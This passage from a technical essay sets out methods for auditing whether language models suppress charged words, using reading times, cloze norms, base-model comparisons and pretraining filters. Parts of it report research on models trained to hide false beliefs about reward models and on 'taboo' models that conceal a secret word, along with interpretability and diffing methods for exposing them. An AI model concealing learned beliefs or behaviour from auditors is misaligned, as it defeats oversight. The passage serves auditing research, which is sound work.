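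Smith and Levy's data also supported a logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and the time readers spent on it. Ten people each read about 51,500 words of British newspapers while a camera tracked their eyes, and 32 students read passages of a few hundred words at their own pace. Smith and Levy estimated each word's probability mainly from the two words before it. The relationship held from nearly certain words to those with a probability of one in a million. A drop from one in 100,000 to one in a million slowed readers as much as a drop from one in ten to one in a hundred.

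Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, objected that predictable words in natural text also tend to be short and common, and that two preceding words are a poor guide to what people expect. They therefore wrote the 216 sets of three sentences that include the "glasses" examples. Each of 216 people read one sentence from every set at their own pace. Brothers and Kuperberg added up the times for the target word and the two words after it, which were the same in all three versions. The last two columns below apply the slopes they estimated to the averages they observed:

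| People who supplied the word | Observed time | Straight line | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 933 ms | 933 ms | 938 ms |
| 20% | 953 ms | 952 ms | 945 ms |
| 1% | 957 ms | 957 ms | 960 ms |

In the linear fit, reading time falls by 27 ms as the word's probability goes from zero to one. In the logarithmic fit, which is clearly worse, reading time rises by 11 ms for each tenfold drop in probability, or about 3.3 ms per bit. Brothers and Kuperberg found the same pattern when 36 students named pictures after hearing the start of a sentence, and when they pooled data from 218 readers in eight earlier eye-tracking experiments.

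However, cloze probabilities can't distinguish between very unlikely words, which are the words on which the two shapes differ most. Brothers and Kuperberg saw this problem. None of their respondents supplied "hose" after "Over at the loading dock they needed a long" or "farm" after "My uncle is installing solar panels on his", but a model based on the two preceding words made "hose" 250 times as likely as "farm". They added that model's probabilities to the regression, then those of a larger neural network, and neither improved it. The test was weak because these probabilities had low correlations with people's answers, 0.15 for the simple model and 0.36 for the network.

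In *Are word predictability effects really linear?* (2024), Shain, Meister and colleagues reanalysed the same reading times with probabilities from GPT-2. Reading times were again linearly related to cloze probabilities but logarithmically related to GPT-2's, which predicted the times about as well as cloze did. They suggest that people give typical answers and neglect other natural continuations. After "The web had been spun by the large", nearly everyone writes "spider", but the sentence could continue "large and" or, as a metaphor, "large multinational".

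The same group's main study, *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024), covered six collections of natural text with more than 2.2 million data points. The researchers fitted a flexible model that could learn any shape, then compared a straight line with several fixed curves on held-out data. The logarithm predicted best overall, and the straight line did worse than every curve based on surprisal. On the Provo passages, this was true even when the probabilities came from people.

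In the most direct test, Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences. *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear* reports a logarithmic relationship between a word's predictability and both first-fixation and first-pass durations, clearest with GPT-2's probabilities. Confounds in natural text can't explain this result, because the sentences were controlled. A logarithm is therefore the better assumption, though the self-paced result still needs an explanation and the evidence for very rare words depends on models.

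The choice between a linear and a logarithmic relationship can greatly change an audit's estimates. Suppose people take 5 ms longer to read a charged word than a matched control word with a probability of 20 per cent. With Brothers and Kuperberg's slopes, the charged word's estimated probability is 1.5 per cent under the linear relationship and 7 per cent under the logarithmic one, a difference of 2.2 bits. If the gap is 11 ms, the logarithmic estimate is 2 per cent, but no probability fits the linear relationship, because even a probability of zero would add only 5.4 ms.

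If reading time depended linearly on a word's probability, rather than on the logarithm of that probability, the method would be useless for very rare words. Suppose readers expect a slur with a probability of one in a hundred and a model gives it one in ten thousand, a shortfall of 6.6 bits. Under the logarithmic relationship, the model's probability implies a reading time 22 ms longer than the readers' probability does. Under the linear one, the difference is about a quarter of a millisecond, which no experiment could detect.

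### What GPT-2 adds to cloze answers

Before making GPT-2's probabilities coarser, Nair and Oh compared the unaltered model with cloze answers as predictors of reading time. They used Brothers and Kuperberg's sentences, the Provo passages and the UCL corpus, which consists of sentences from online novels. These gave six measures, two from self-paced reading and four from eye tracking.

They first looked for the best way to enter the cloze answers into the regression. They scored each version by log-likelihood, which is higher when the regression makes the observed times more probable. Raw cloze probability raised the log-likelihood by about 92 and cloze surprisal raised it by about 150, so a curve again described the relationship between cloze probability and reading time better than a straight line.

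Nair and Oh then fitted regressions with cloze alone, GPT-2 alone and both, and tested each on held-out data. Using both improved on cloze alone for all four eye-tracking measures, but did not reliably improve on GPT-2 alone for any of the six measures. Neither source predicted the self-paced times very well.

This suggests that GPT-2 could be a cheap substitute for human respondents on ordinary words, which make up most of the average. Charged words need a separate test, because a model could predict reading times well on "glasses" and "farm" while giving slurs far too little probability, and the average would hardly change.

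### How a reading-time audit would work

The auditor writes sentences with charged words and others with control words, and records how long people take to read both. The regression is fitted to some of the control words, using the audited model's surprisal, and then predicts times for the remaining control words and for the charged ones. If the model suppresses the charged words, its surprisal is higher than readers' own, so the predicted times are too long:

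estimated shortfall = (predicted time − observed time) ÷ b

In an invented example where the slope b is 3 ms per bit, the regression predicts an average of 310 ms for the charged words, but people take 301 ms. The difference is 9 ms, or 3 bits. For the remaining control words, the regression predicts 300 ms and people take 297 ms, a difference of 3 ms, or 1 bit. Subtracting this leaves 2 bits that are specific to the charged words. The slope has to come from the audited model, because a model that makes all its probabilities more extreme will have larger surprisals and so fewer milliseconds per bit.

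*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) has applied this procedure, for a different purpose, to garden-path sentences. These sentences mislead the reader about their grammar, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell". The study estimates the relationship between surprisal and reading time from ordinary filler sentences, then uses it to predict the slowdown at the word that reveals the mistake and the two words after it.

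*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) reports that surprisal severely underpredicted the slowdown on such sentences in earlier work. One explanation is that readers have to go back and work out the grammar again, which takes time however probable the word was. With charged words too, a gap between predicted and observed reading times may come from something other than the model's probabilities.

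### How many readings it would take

Single reading times are very noisy compared with the effect of one bit. Suppose that each bit adds 3 ms and that readings vary by about 100 ms for reasons the regression can't explain. The standard error of the average over n readings is then

standard error in bits = 100 ÷ (3 × √n)

This reaches one bit at about 1,100 readings, for example with 22 people each reading 50 charged words. Even then, the true average shortfall could easily be 2 bits higher or lower than the estimate.

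Real data can be noisier than this. The fit statistics that Brothers and Kuperberg report imply noise of roughly 240 ms in their three-word reading times. With their slope of 3.3 ms per bit, a standard error of one bit would require about 5,300 readings. This is feasible. Timkey and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 368 people, who could supply that many readings if each read about 15 charged words.

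Comparing charged words with control words adds more error. Brothers and Kuperberg collected 46,656 readings. In an experiment of that size, with half the readings on charged words and half on control words, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 bits. The experiment would usually detect an average shortfall of 2 bits but would often miss one of 1 bit.

Even this assumes that the words differ only in ways the regression covers. If the average times for individual words also varied by 20 ms for unrelated reasons, that variation would add about 0.8 bits of error to a comparison of 108 charged words with 108 control words. Using more words would reduce that error, but recruiting more readers would not.

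Reading times are too noisy to show how strongly readers expect a single word. With a hundred readers, the estimate of the word's surprisal would have a standard error of about 7 bits. A hundred cloze answers are more precise: if 20 people supply the word, its surprisal can be estimated to within a range 1.2 bits wide. Reading times are best suited to testing whether a whole category of words is suppressed.

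### Whether existing texts contain enough charged words

An auditor could avoid running a new experiment if existing reading data already included enough charged words. That seems unlikely. The UCL sentences are a poor choice from the start, because the researchers who chose them kept only sentences made up entirely of frequent words. For three other collections, the table below shows how many readings of charged words to expect if one word in 10,000 were charged, a rate assumed for illustration:

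| Texts | Words | Readers | Expected readings of charged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories (ten stories) | 10,245 | 181 | 102 |
| Dundee (newspaper editorials) | 51,501 | 10 | 52 |
| Provo (short passages) | 2,746 | 84 | 23 |

The Natural Stories figure accounts for most participants reading only five of the ten stories. All three collections together would supply about 180 readings, a sixth of the more optimistic requirement. The rate will differ between categories, since editorials probably contain many political words and very few slurs. An auditor can check by searching the texts for the April audit's 1,177 words. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a regularly updated survey of datasets, could help them find more texts. Collections of model-written texts like *EMTeC* would be a poor place to look, because a model that avoids charged words will write few of them.

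Charged words in natural text would also tend to be hard to predict. *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* found that only 5 per cent of the content words in 55 passages were highly predictable, and that most words had a competitor that people expected more. Readers did not slow down when the likelier word did not appear, and on several measures they were faster. This is useful for an audit because it suggests that a likelier, milder alternative would not by itself slow people's reading of the charged word.

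Most auditors would therefore have to write their own sentences. Raizen, Vergis and Christianson discuss the difficulties of designing such material in *Using eye-tracking to examine the reading of texts containing taboo words*. Each sentence has to make the charged word plausible, and its control sentence has to match it in everything except the charge.

### Larger models and assistants

A model's surprisal can also fit reading times badly for reasons unrelated to suppression. In 2020, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues tested more than two dozen models in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* and found that the models that predicted the next word better generally also predicted reading times better.

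Larger models reversed this pattern. Oh and Schuler compared 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on Natural Stories and Dundee. Within each family, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and the fit worsened as model size increased. The larger models predicted nouns, adjectives and names better than readers did, so the regressions underestimated reading times for those words. To compensate, the regressions overestimated reading times for function words such as conjunctions.

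The likely reason is that large models learn facts and phrases from far more text than anyone reads. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) reports that most models of current sizes fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and then move away from human expectations. The larger models in Oh and Schuler's comparison had trained on far more than that, one family on about 247 billion tokens. Shain and colleagues had wondered whether GPT-3's training data included the reading texts, but *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that such leakage does not explain the effect of size.

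This bias is opposite to the effect of suppression and could hide it. Suppose a sentence about the Congo leads readers to expect "Leopold" with a probability of 0.05, while a large unfiltered model would give the name 0.50. If a filter lowers the model's probability to 0.05, the name's log probability falls by 3.3 bits, but the model now matches readers exactly. Control words can reveal the drop if the model would predict them as well as "Leopold" without the filter, so the controls should be other historical names. Common nouns would be a worse match, and function words worse still. An auditor can't avoid the bias by choosing a small model that fits readers well, as psycholinguists can, because the audit has to use the model under suspicion.

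Post-training also affects how well models fit reading times. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, again on Dundee and Natural Stories. With surprisal as the predictor, the instruction-trained versions of LLaMA-2 and Falcon fitted better than their base models in eight of ten comparisons. The GPT-3.5 models fitted worse than the GPT-3 base model in all four. But the instruction-trained models also predicted the texts less accurately overall, and among base models less accurate prediction usually comes with a better fit. Once Kuribayashi and colleagues allowed for this, 32 of 34 results for the instruction-trained models, including some based on entropy, were worse than expected.

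Their figures also show how much post-training can raise surprisal on ordinary text. For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, perplexity (2 to the power of the average surprisal) rose from 76 to 153 on the Dundee editorials, so average surprisal rose by 1 bit per word. On Natural Stories, it rose by half a bit. Without control words, someone auditing the assistant could mistake this general increase for suppression.

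### When the word itself holds the reader's attention

Control words help less if people read charged words differently just because they are charged. In *Emotion words affect eye fixations during reading*, Scott, O'Donnell and Sereno tracked people's eyes as they read sentences containing a positive word such as "lucky", a negative one such as "angry" or a neutral one such as "plain". The word's emotional charge affected how long people looked at it, and the effect depended on how common the word was. So an auditor can't subtract the same number of milliseconds from the reading time of every charged word.

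In *Effects of context and individual differences on the processing of taboo words* (2017), Christianson and colleagues report two silent-reading experiments, which also measured how likely each reader was to take offence. They conclude that the effects of taboo words depend largely, but not completely, on the context and on readers' attitudes. According to a University of Illinois news report, readers gave taboo words more attention than other words, and spent longer on a taboo word when the speaker was a saint in a situation where swearing was appropriate.

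The audit looks for charged words that people read faster than the model's surprisal predicts, so extra attention to those words would hide suppression. At 3.3 ms per bit, a shortfall of 3 bits makes the predicted reading time 10 ms too long. If people also look at the word for an extra 10 ms because it is offensive, the prediction matches their reading time and the estimated shortfall is zero. If they look for an extra 20 ms, the model appears to overestimate the word's probability by 3 bits. The average reading time for a group of charged words can't separate suppression from extra attention.

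Comparing two models on the same reading times would not solve this. The extra attention would cancel out, but so would the reading times. Only the difference between the models' surprisals would remain, so the auditor would be using the second model as the baseline.

A better solution is to measure the extra attention separately, in sentences where almost everybody expects the charged word. Its surprisal for readers is then close to zero, so if they spend longer on it than on an equally expected control word, the difference must come from the word itself. The auditor can subtract this difference from the reading times in less predictable sentences before estimating the shortfall. Both kinds of sentence should have the same sort of speaker and situation, because the extra attention may change with either.

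## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base model

People differ from a language model in many ways besides suppression, so cloze norms and reading times need extensive correction before an auditor can use them on a charged word. The base model from which an assistant was made is a much closer comparison, because it has the same architecture (the layout of the network), tokeniser and pretraining data. Sharing a tokeniser removes a difference that can by itself change a word's log-probability by more than one bit. The base model also gives an exact probability for every word, however rare or rude, so the auditor doesn't need smoothing or willing respondents. If the assistant gives a word a lower probability than the base model does, the difference comes from something the developer did after pretraining.

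This comparison could help explain why removing Qwen's refusals did not lower its flinch score in the April audit. If Qwen's base model assigns equally low probabilities to the same words, post-training is not the cause of those low probabilities.

### How Diff Mining works

Model diffing means comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find out what a model learned from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text. The paper's starting model is often already an assistant, but the method works the same way with a base model.

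Both models read the same text. At each position, the method subtracts the starting model's logit for every token from the fine-tuned model's:

Δ(token) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the starting model

The text can be unrelated to the fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues mostly used FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and suggest using the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, the method selects the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they were selected.

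In one test, the fine-tuned model had learned false advice about baking, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, even though the contexts came from web pages that were not chosen for their subject.

A single ranking mixes everything the model learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the differences in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. They keep the largest rises in each row and set everything else to zero. They then use non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative numbers. One gives the weight of each topic in each context, and the other the weight of each token in each topic. Tokens that tend to rise together are grouped into the same topic. For a model trained on false claims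 about both cakes and computer code, one topic consisted of baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained mostly coding words, and a third contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

The main alternative compares the models' activations, the values inside the network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of random text and translated the average into words (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). This worked well for narrowly fine-tuned models, but adding ordinary text to the training data removed most of the traces. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared this method with Diff Mining on cake models whose training data ranged from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake text. At every mixture, Diff Mining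 found a larger share of relevant tokens, and an AI agent given those tokens described the training more accurately.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of the 52. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The tokens it found depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and arithmetic problems produced "odds", which matched one about how to write probabilities.

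All of these results concern tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. An earlier abstract of *Diff Mining* described the tokens it finds as "amplified or suppressed", but the August 2026 version mentions only amplified ones.

### From logits to bits

A logit difference is not yet a shortfall. If fine-tuning added 5 to every logit, every Δ would be 5, but the softmax would multiply each token's score and the total by the same factor, so no probability would change. To get a shortfall, the auditor has to subtract this common part:

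shortfall = (C − Δ(token)) ÷ 0.693

C = natural logarithm of the sum, over all tokens, of (starting probability × e^Δ)

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts the result to bits. C is the same for every token in a context. It is a kind of average of the logit rises, weighted toward tokens that were likely under the starting model. A token loses probability whenever its logit rises by less than C.

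Suppose a base model gives "financial" a probability of 0.5, "eviction" 0.3 and "deportation" 0.2. Post-training raises the first two logits by 2 and the logit for "deportation" by 1. C is then 1.87, and the probability of "deportation" falls from 0.20 to 0.08, a shortfall of 1.2 bits, even though its logit went up.

Subtracting C does not change the order of the tokens within a context, so Diff Mining's main ranking would be the same with log-probabilities, as Kocher and colleagues point out. But C matters for any result that uses the size or sign of the differences, including the factorisation. In the cake model, the logit for "Applied" rose in about two-thirds of the contexts, and its average change across all contexts was +0.67. If C also averaged 0.67, the word's average log-probability did not change.

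An auditor can avoid the problem by working with log-probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, the shortfall is the base model's log-probability for the whole word minus the assistant's, both corrected for the following space. The auditor should also use sentences in which the charged word fits, since a slur is seldom a likely next word after the first 30 tokens of a random web page. Kocher and colleagues found that simple averages of logit differences over all their contexts often gave noisy results or none, but they were searching a whole vocabulary for unknown words, which is harder than starting with a list of suspected words.

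### Models trained never to say one word

Testing whether a method can find a suppressed word requires a model whose suppressed word is known. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built 20 such models. Each plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about one secret noun, such as "smile", but never says it. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the user either guesses wrongly or asks for another hint, and the secret word never appears. All 20 were trained from the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, so comparing one of them with that model shows the effect of the game training alone.

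Direct questions never produced the secret word, but Cywiński and colleagues could often find it in the middle layers with the logit lens. This technique converts an intermediate layer's activations into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In the "smile" model, "smile" reached a high probability around layers 30 to 37, although the model did not write it. In three-quarters of the models, the secret word was among the lens's top five candidates for at least one of ten prompts.

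Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on the "smile" model. The 20 highest-ranked tokens included "photographers", "selfies", "emojis" and "photos", but not "smile". More than half of the 20 were dashes attached to short words, such as "—you", which probably reflects the style of the hints. An auditor who saw only this list might well guess "camera" before "smile".

The obvious next step is to reverse the ranking and count how often each token is among the 100 whose logits fell most. Kocher and colleagues did not report this ranking, so whether it would recover "smile" is unknown.

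Fine-tuning might not lower the logit of "smile", because the training did not penalise the word directly. The conversations omitted "smile" from places where it would have fitted, which should lower its logit there, but they were also full of hints about smiling, which could raise it elsewhere. On random web pages, the increase could outweigh the decrease. The word's absence from the top 20 does not show that its logit fell, since it could have risen in every context by slightly less than the logits of the listed tokens.

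The secret words are also probable in some contexts. Cywiński and colleagues played three turns of the game and then began the model's next reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is". The models completed it with the secret word in 57.5 per cent of attempts. This shows that a word can be absent from a model's ordinary replies and still be its most likely completion in another context. It does not prove that training raised the word's probability there, because the starting model might have produced the same word from the same hints.

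A ranking of lowered tokens would also contain many irrelevant ones. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes a way to improve a model's answers to set problems by adjusting the logits of its tokens. The adjustment lowered 5,602 tokens, most of them harmless. They included "Question", which tends to start a new exercise, and "Reply" and "Posted by", which appear on web forums. Some of this lowering is unavoidable, because raising the probability of some tokens must lower that of others.

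Other entries could be tokens that were never plausible. Diff Mining listed fragments of computer code alongside "kitten" among the tokens raised most in a model trained to like cats. A reversed ranking would probably include similar fragments, perhaps one that fell from a probability of one in a billion to one in a hundred billion. The auditor could exclude these by ignoring any token to which the starting model gave a probability below, say, one in 10,000.

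With 20 models, an auditor can run a better test than a ranking for a single model. For each secret word, the auditor could compare how much its log-probability changed in its own model, the one whose secret word it is, with how much it changed in the other 19. Effects common to all the models, such as more frequent dashes, would cancel out. If the training had no special effect on secret words, about one of the 20 would fall further in its own model than in any other. Four or more would do so by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. The auditor should run this test separately on web pages and on replies in the game, because the results may differ.

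Comparing activations has recovered many of the secret words in taboo models. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used 21 of these models and looked for groups of activations that occurred in the fine-tuned model but not in its base model. In 17 of the 21, at least one such group had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 the word came first. But taboo models have to represent the word to give hints about it. An assistant doesn't have to represent a slur to avoid it, so the same method might find nothing.

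A method that works on the taboo models may not work on commercial assistants. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning leaves unrealistically clear traces. For this reason, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added ten times as much unrelated chat data when they trained new taboo models for "gold", "moon" and "flag" in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

### Why ordinary words fall too

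Post-training changes much more than the use of charged words. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured how highly base models ranked each token that their fine-tuned versions wrote in answer to 1,000 instructions. In the main comparison, with Llama 2, the base model ranked 77.7 per cent of the tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. The rest were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The differences were largest at the start of an answer.

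Later studies found that the amount of change depends on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the method and found that training on example answers shifted many more tokens than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. A substantial part of the shift was in content as well as presentation. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared whole sets of next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. More than 83 per cent of positions showed almost no difference under one training method, and more than 98 per cent under another.

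These figures are reassuring about most of the text, but they could miss suppression completely. The method of Lin and colleagues covers only the tokens that the assistant wrote, and it tends not to write suppressed words. If "eviction" remains the most likely word while the probability of "deportation" falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the position counts as unchanged. *Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which covers every token but gives little weight to unlikely ones. A word whose probability falls from 0.002 to 0.0002 has a shortfall of 3.3 bits but adds only about 0.0006 bits to the divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit.

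Post-training lowers the probability of many words that aren't suspected of being suppressed, because it concentrates probability on fewer words. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It equals 2 to the power of the average entropy in bits, so a model choosing evenly among 12 tokens has a branching factor of 12. In Llama models, post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

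A drop of that size produces large shortfalls on words that nobody meant to suppress. Suppose a base model considers 12 words equally likely, each with a probability of 0.083. If post-training raises one of them to 0.974 and splits the rest equally among the other 11, the branching factor falls from 12 to 1.2. Each of the 11 now has a probability of 0.0024 and a shortfall of 5.1 bits. All 11 would look heavily suppressed, whether or not they were charged words.

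Penalising one word can have a similar effect on its neighbours. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *SPS* (2026) derives it for whole sequences of tokens. A training step against a word lowers that word's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the word's current probability. The likeliest word therefore gains most, and after the softmax the others can lose probability even though their logits rose. The table shows one exaggerated step against "deportation", with invented starting probabilities:

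| Word | Before | Change in logit | After | Shortfall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eviction | 0.60 | +1.2 | 0.80 | −0.4 |
| danger | 0.20 | +0.4 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| hardship | 0.15 | +0.3 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| deportation | 0.05 | −1.9 | 0.003 | 4.1 |

In a real network, the same step also changes the logits in other sentences, so the result is less tidy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* found that squeezing is stronger when the penalised answer was already improbable, as slurs usually are. An auditor might therefore find shortfalls on "danger" and "hardship" that are side effects of suppressing another word.

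An assistant can also give lower probability than its base model to words in general when somebody else wrote the text. Kuribayashi and colleagues measured a gap of this kind on newspaper editorials, at 1 bit per word. The auditor therefore still needs control words to distinguish this general gap from the suppression of particular words.

The auditor can also choose sentences that reduce the side effects. *Nudging* (2024) reports that base models and assistants disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, so a sentence with one natural completion should be less affected by changes in style. The charged word should come well into the reply, because the two models differ most at the start. The auditor should give both models the same preceding words, since Yang and colleagues found that a short opening in an assistant's style also narrows a base model's choices.

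Kocher and colleagues came across some indirect evidence that post-training suppresses vulgar words in particular. Tokens related to pornography often rose when the fine-tuning data for the cake models and similar ones included more ordinary pretraining text. The researchers suggest that earlier training may have suppressed these tokens and the ordinary text brought them back, or that the added text may have contained a lot of vulgar language. An auditor could distinguish the two explanations by giving the same extra training to a base model and to the assistant trained from it. If the tokens rose much more in the assistant, earlier suppression would be the more likely explanation.

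### Plain text or conversation

The auditor also has to decide how to present the sentences. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's messages from the replies. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, left the template out because it keeps a model to a conversational manner and can hide what it learned in fine-tuning. They gave the models openings as short as "The" and drew each next token from a combination of the two models' log-probabilities:

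score = (1 + β) × log p(fine-tuned) − β × log p(starting)

With β set to 1, this method exaggerates the increases in word probability that fine-tuning caused. In 16 of 20 fine-tuned models, the resulting texts contained several specific facts from the training documents, such as names and numbers.

Omitting the template may instead cause an audit to understate suppression. If post-training taught a model to avoid a word in its replies, the model may still use the word when it continues a novel or a news story. The shortfall might be, for example, 0.3 bits in plain text and 3 bits in a conversation, and users of the assistant will mostly encounter the larger one. But the base model has had little or no training on the template's markers, so its probabilities after them are a doubtful baseline. One compromise is to give the base model the same conversation as a plain transcript, as Lin and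 colleagues did with a simple text layout. Reporting both results can show how much the shortfall depends on the format.

Swapping the two models in the formula would amplify words whose probability fine-tuning lowered, and might find suppressed words that aren't on any list of suspected words. Brzozowski and colleagues allow only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most probable token. That rule would exclude a strongly suppressed word, so the swapped version would have to apply it to the base model's probabilities instead.

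### When the base model is missing or already altered

All these comparisons require a base model, which developers do not publish for many commercial assistants. Cywiński and colleagues note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that outside auditors generally cannot see inside a model before its release, so they can only send it text and read its replies.

Partial access to the assistant can still be useful if the base model is public. According to Kocher and colleagues, some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, perhaps the top five. A charged word will often be missing from this list, but its probability then cannot exceed that of the last token listed. If the fifth token has a probability of 0.02 and the base model gives a one-token charged word 0.20, the shortfall is at least 3.3 bits. If the base model gives the word only 0.01, the list cannot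 establish whether there is a shortfall.

An auditor without a base model might use a substitute. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a fine-tuned model with a reference that has been told to behave safely, and reports that this still exposes behaviour that training had hidden. This reference would be a poor baseline for slurs, because the instruction would probably lower their probability too. A model that suppressed slurs could then have a shortfall of zero or less.

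Comparing a model with its published base model can't detect suppression that began in pretraining. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered text would give a charged word a probability of 0.20. Filtering the pretraining data lowers this to 0.05 in the base model, and post-training lowers it to 0.04 in the assistant. The assistant's shortfall is 2.3 bits relative to the unfiltered model, but only 0.3 bits relative to the base model. Detecting the other 2 bits would require a comparison with a model whose training data still contained the text that the filter removed.

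## Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered text

To measure the effect of a pretraining filter, an auditor needs two models trained the same way except for the filter. Few such pairs exist, and the expected difference between them depends on how the filter works.

### How removing documents changes the probability of a word

The simplest filter is a word list. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) describes the one used for the original version of C4, a large collection of web pages. This filter removed every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". It would therefore remove a page that quoted a listed slur to condemn it, including all the ordinary words on that page.

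Other filters use a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document, and remove documents that score above a threshold. Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be toxic. They warn that the API marks some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who labelled its training data.

Both kinds of filter usually remove whole documents, so the effect on a word depends on what else disappears with it. Suppose a charged word follows a certain opening in a share p of cases. The filter removes a share r of those cases, and a share s of the cases in which some other word follows. A model that learned the remaining text perfectly would give the charged word

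probability after filtering = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

If p is 0.20 and a word list removes 90 per cent of the cases with the charged word but only 10 per cent of the others, the probability falls to 0.027, a shortfall of 2.9 bits. If a classifier removes 90 per cent of everything written on the subject, r and s are equal and the probability stays at 0.20. The model would have learned from a tenth as many examples, so its estimate would be less reliable, but it should not be biased towards a milder word. Heavy filtering of a subject may therefore not produce a large shortfall on its vocabulary.

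Current developers apply several filters in turn. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the data for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Its English web text started at 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length left 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion. The company also filtered out "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information, but in describing this step it does not explain how it recognised such content or how much it removed. It recorded the number of blocked words and phrases on each web page, but a page can be counted without being removed, so an outsider can't tell from this number which words the filtering affected.

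### Pairs that differ only in the filter

Longpre and colleagues carried out an early large experiment on such choices. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For C4, they began with a version that had not been through the word list, then removed documents above one of five toxicity thresholds:

| Toxicity score above which they removed documents | Text kept | Change in question-answering performance |
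|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

The questions were unrelated to toxicity, and the loss may simply be due to the smaller amount of training text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced toxic text least often but were also the worst at recognising it, even after further training on that task.

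To measure toxic writing, Longpre and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each prompt and used the Perspective API to check whether any were toxic. This is weak evidence about particular words, because the toxicity rate could fall if the model used milder words or if it changed the subject. They had also used the API to filter the training text, so the test would miss any offensive language that the filter had missed.

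A quality filter that kept text resembling sources such as Wikipedia and books had the opposite effect, and the resulting models produced more toxic text than the unfiltered one. This may be partly because the books in the Pile scored high on quality but also contained the most profane and sexual language. Knowing that a developer filtered its data is therefore not enough to predict whether charged words became less likely. Reflection AI included well-written documents on taboo subjects among the hard cases for testing its quality classifier.

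EleutherAI trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text, to study a narrower filter meant to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers. The strong version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A weaker version passed those documents to a classifier and restored the ones classified as harmless. EleutherAI repeated a little of the filtered models' training text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

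The main test of the missing knowledge had 1,076 questions with four possible answers each. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The unfiltered model gave the right answer the highest probability on 36.3 per cent of questions, and the strongly filtered one on 24.4 per cent, about what guessing would give. On a general knowledge test, filtering lowered the score only from 44.9 to 43.2 per cent.

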